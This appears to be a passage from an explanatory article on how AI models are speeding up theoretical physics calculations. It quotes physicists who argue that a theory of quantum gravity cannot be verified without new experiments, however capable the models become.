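The physicists were already using AI heavily. One had spent a year and 500 pages on the calculations for his doctoral thesis, and Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the core of them in ten hours. In the first ten months of 2026, theorists posted about 30 per cent more papers on high-energy physics than in the same period of 2025, whereas the number had never grown by more than 8 per cent a year in the previous 20 years. None of the new papers contained a major discovery by AI, and nobody could read them all. Because calculations took less work, the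 number of results had grown much faster than the time available to judge them.

Aaronson told Kagan-Kans that AI mastered mathematics and programming first because both have built-in ways to check answers, which AI training depends on. Some physicists he knows think their field is only 6 to 12 months behind mathematics. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard expects AI to take most of the creative steps and write whole papers without help by the summer of 2027.

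A theory of quantum gravity would unite general relativity with quantum mechanics. Daniel Harlow of MIT says that no proof checker can certify that someone has found one, and that it is not even clear what the rules are. He sees this as a difficulty that more capable models would not automatically remove. The formulas for search cost assume that the searcher has a language for writing candidates and a verifier for testing them. Physicists disagree about what candidate theories of quantum gravity should look like, so nobody can say how many bits the search involves.

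A mathematical proof may also fail to answer a physical question. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the benchmark's faulty answers, said that no physicist cared about OpenAI's 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory is well defined, because they had all assumed it was. *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Чанг, 2026), a New York Times article in Russian translation, reports a similar view from Marcela Carena, head of Canada's Perimeter Institute for theoretical physics. She points out that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not describe our universe.

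Karch thinks that quantum gravity lacks experiments, not ideas. String theory, the leading candidate, allows for something like 10^500 universes. Singling out ours would take about 1,660 bits of evidence, and physicists have no instrument that could supply it. They would need a collider about 10^15 times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider to observe the quantum effects of gravity directly, and with the same technology its radius would be hundreds of light years.

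On 25 November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford, published a proposal for a theory of quantum gravity. He had worked out several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over a few months, using about 400 million tokens. No experiment can yet test the proposal, though some people online announced that AI had found the theory of everything.
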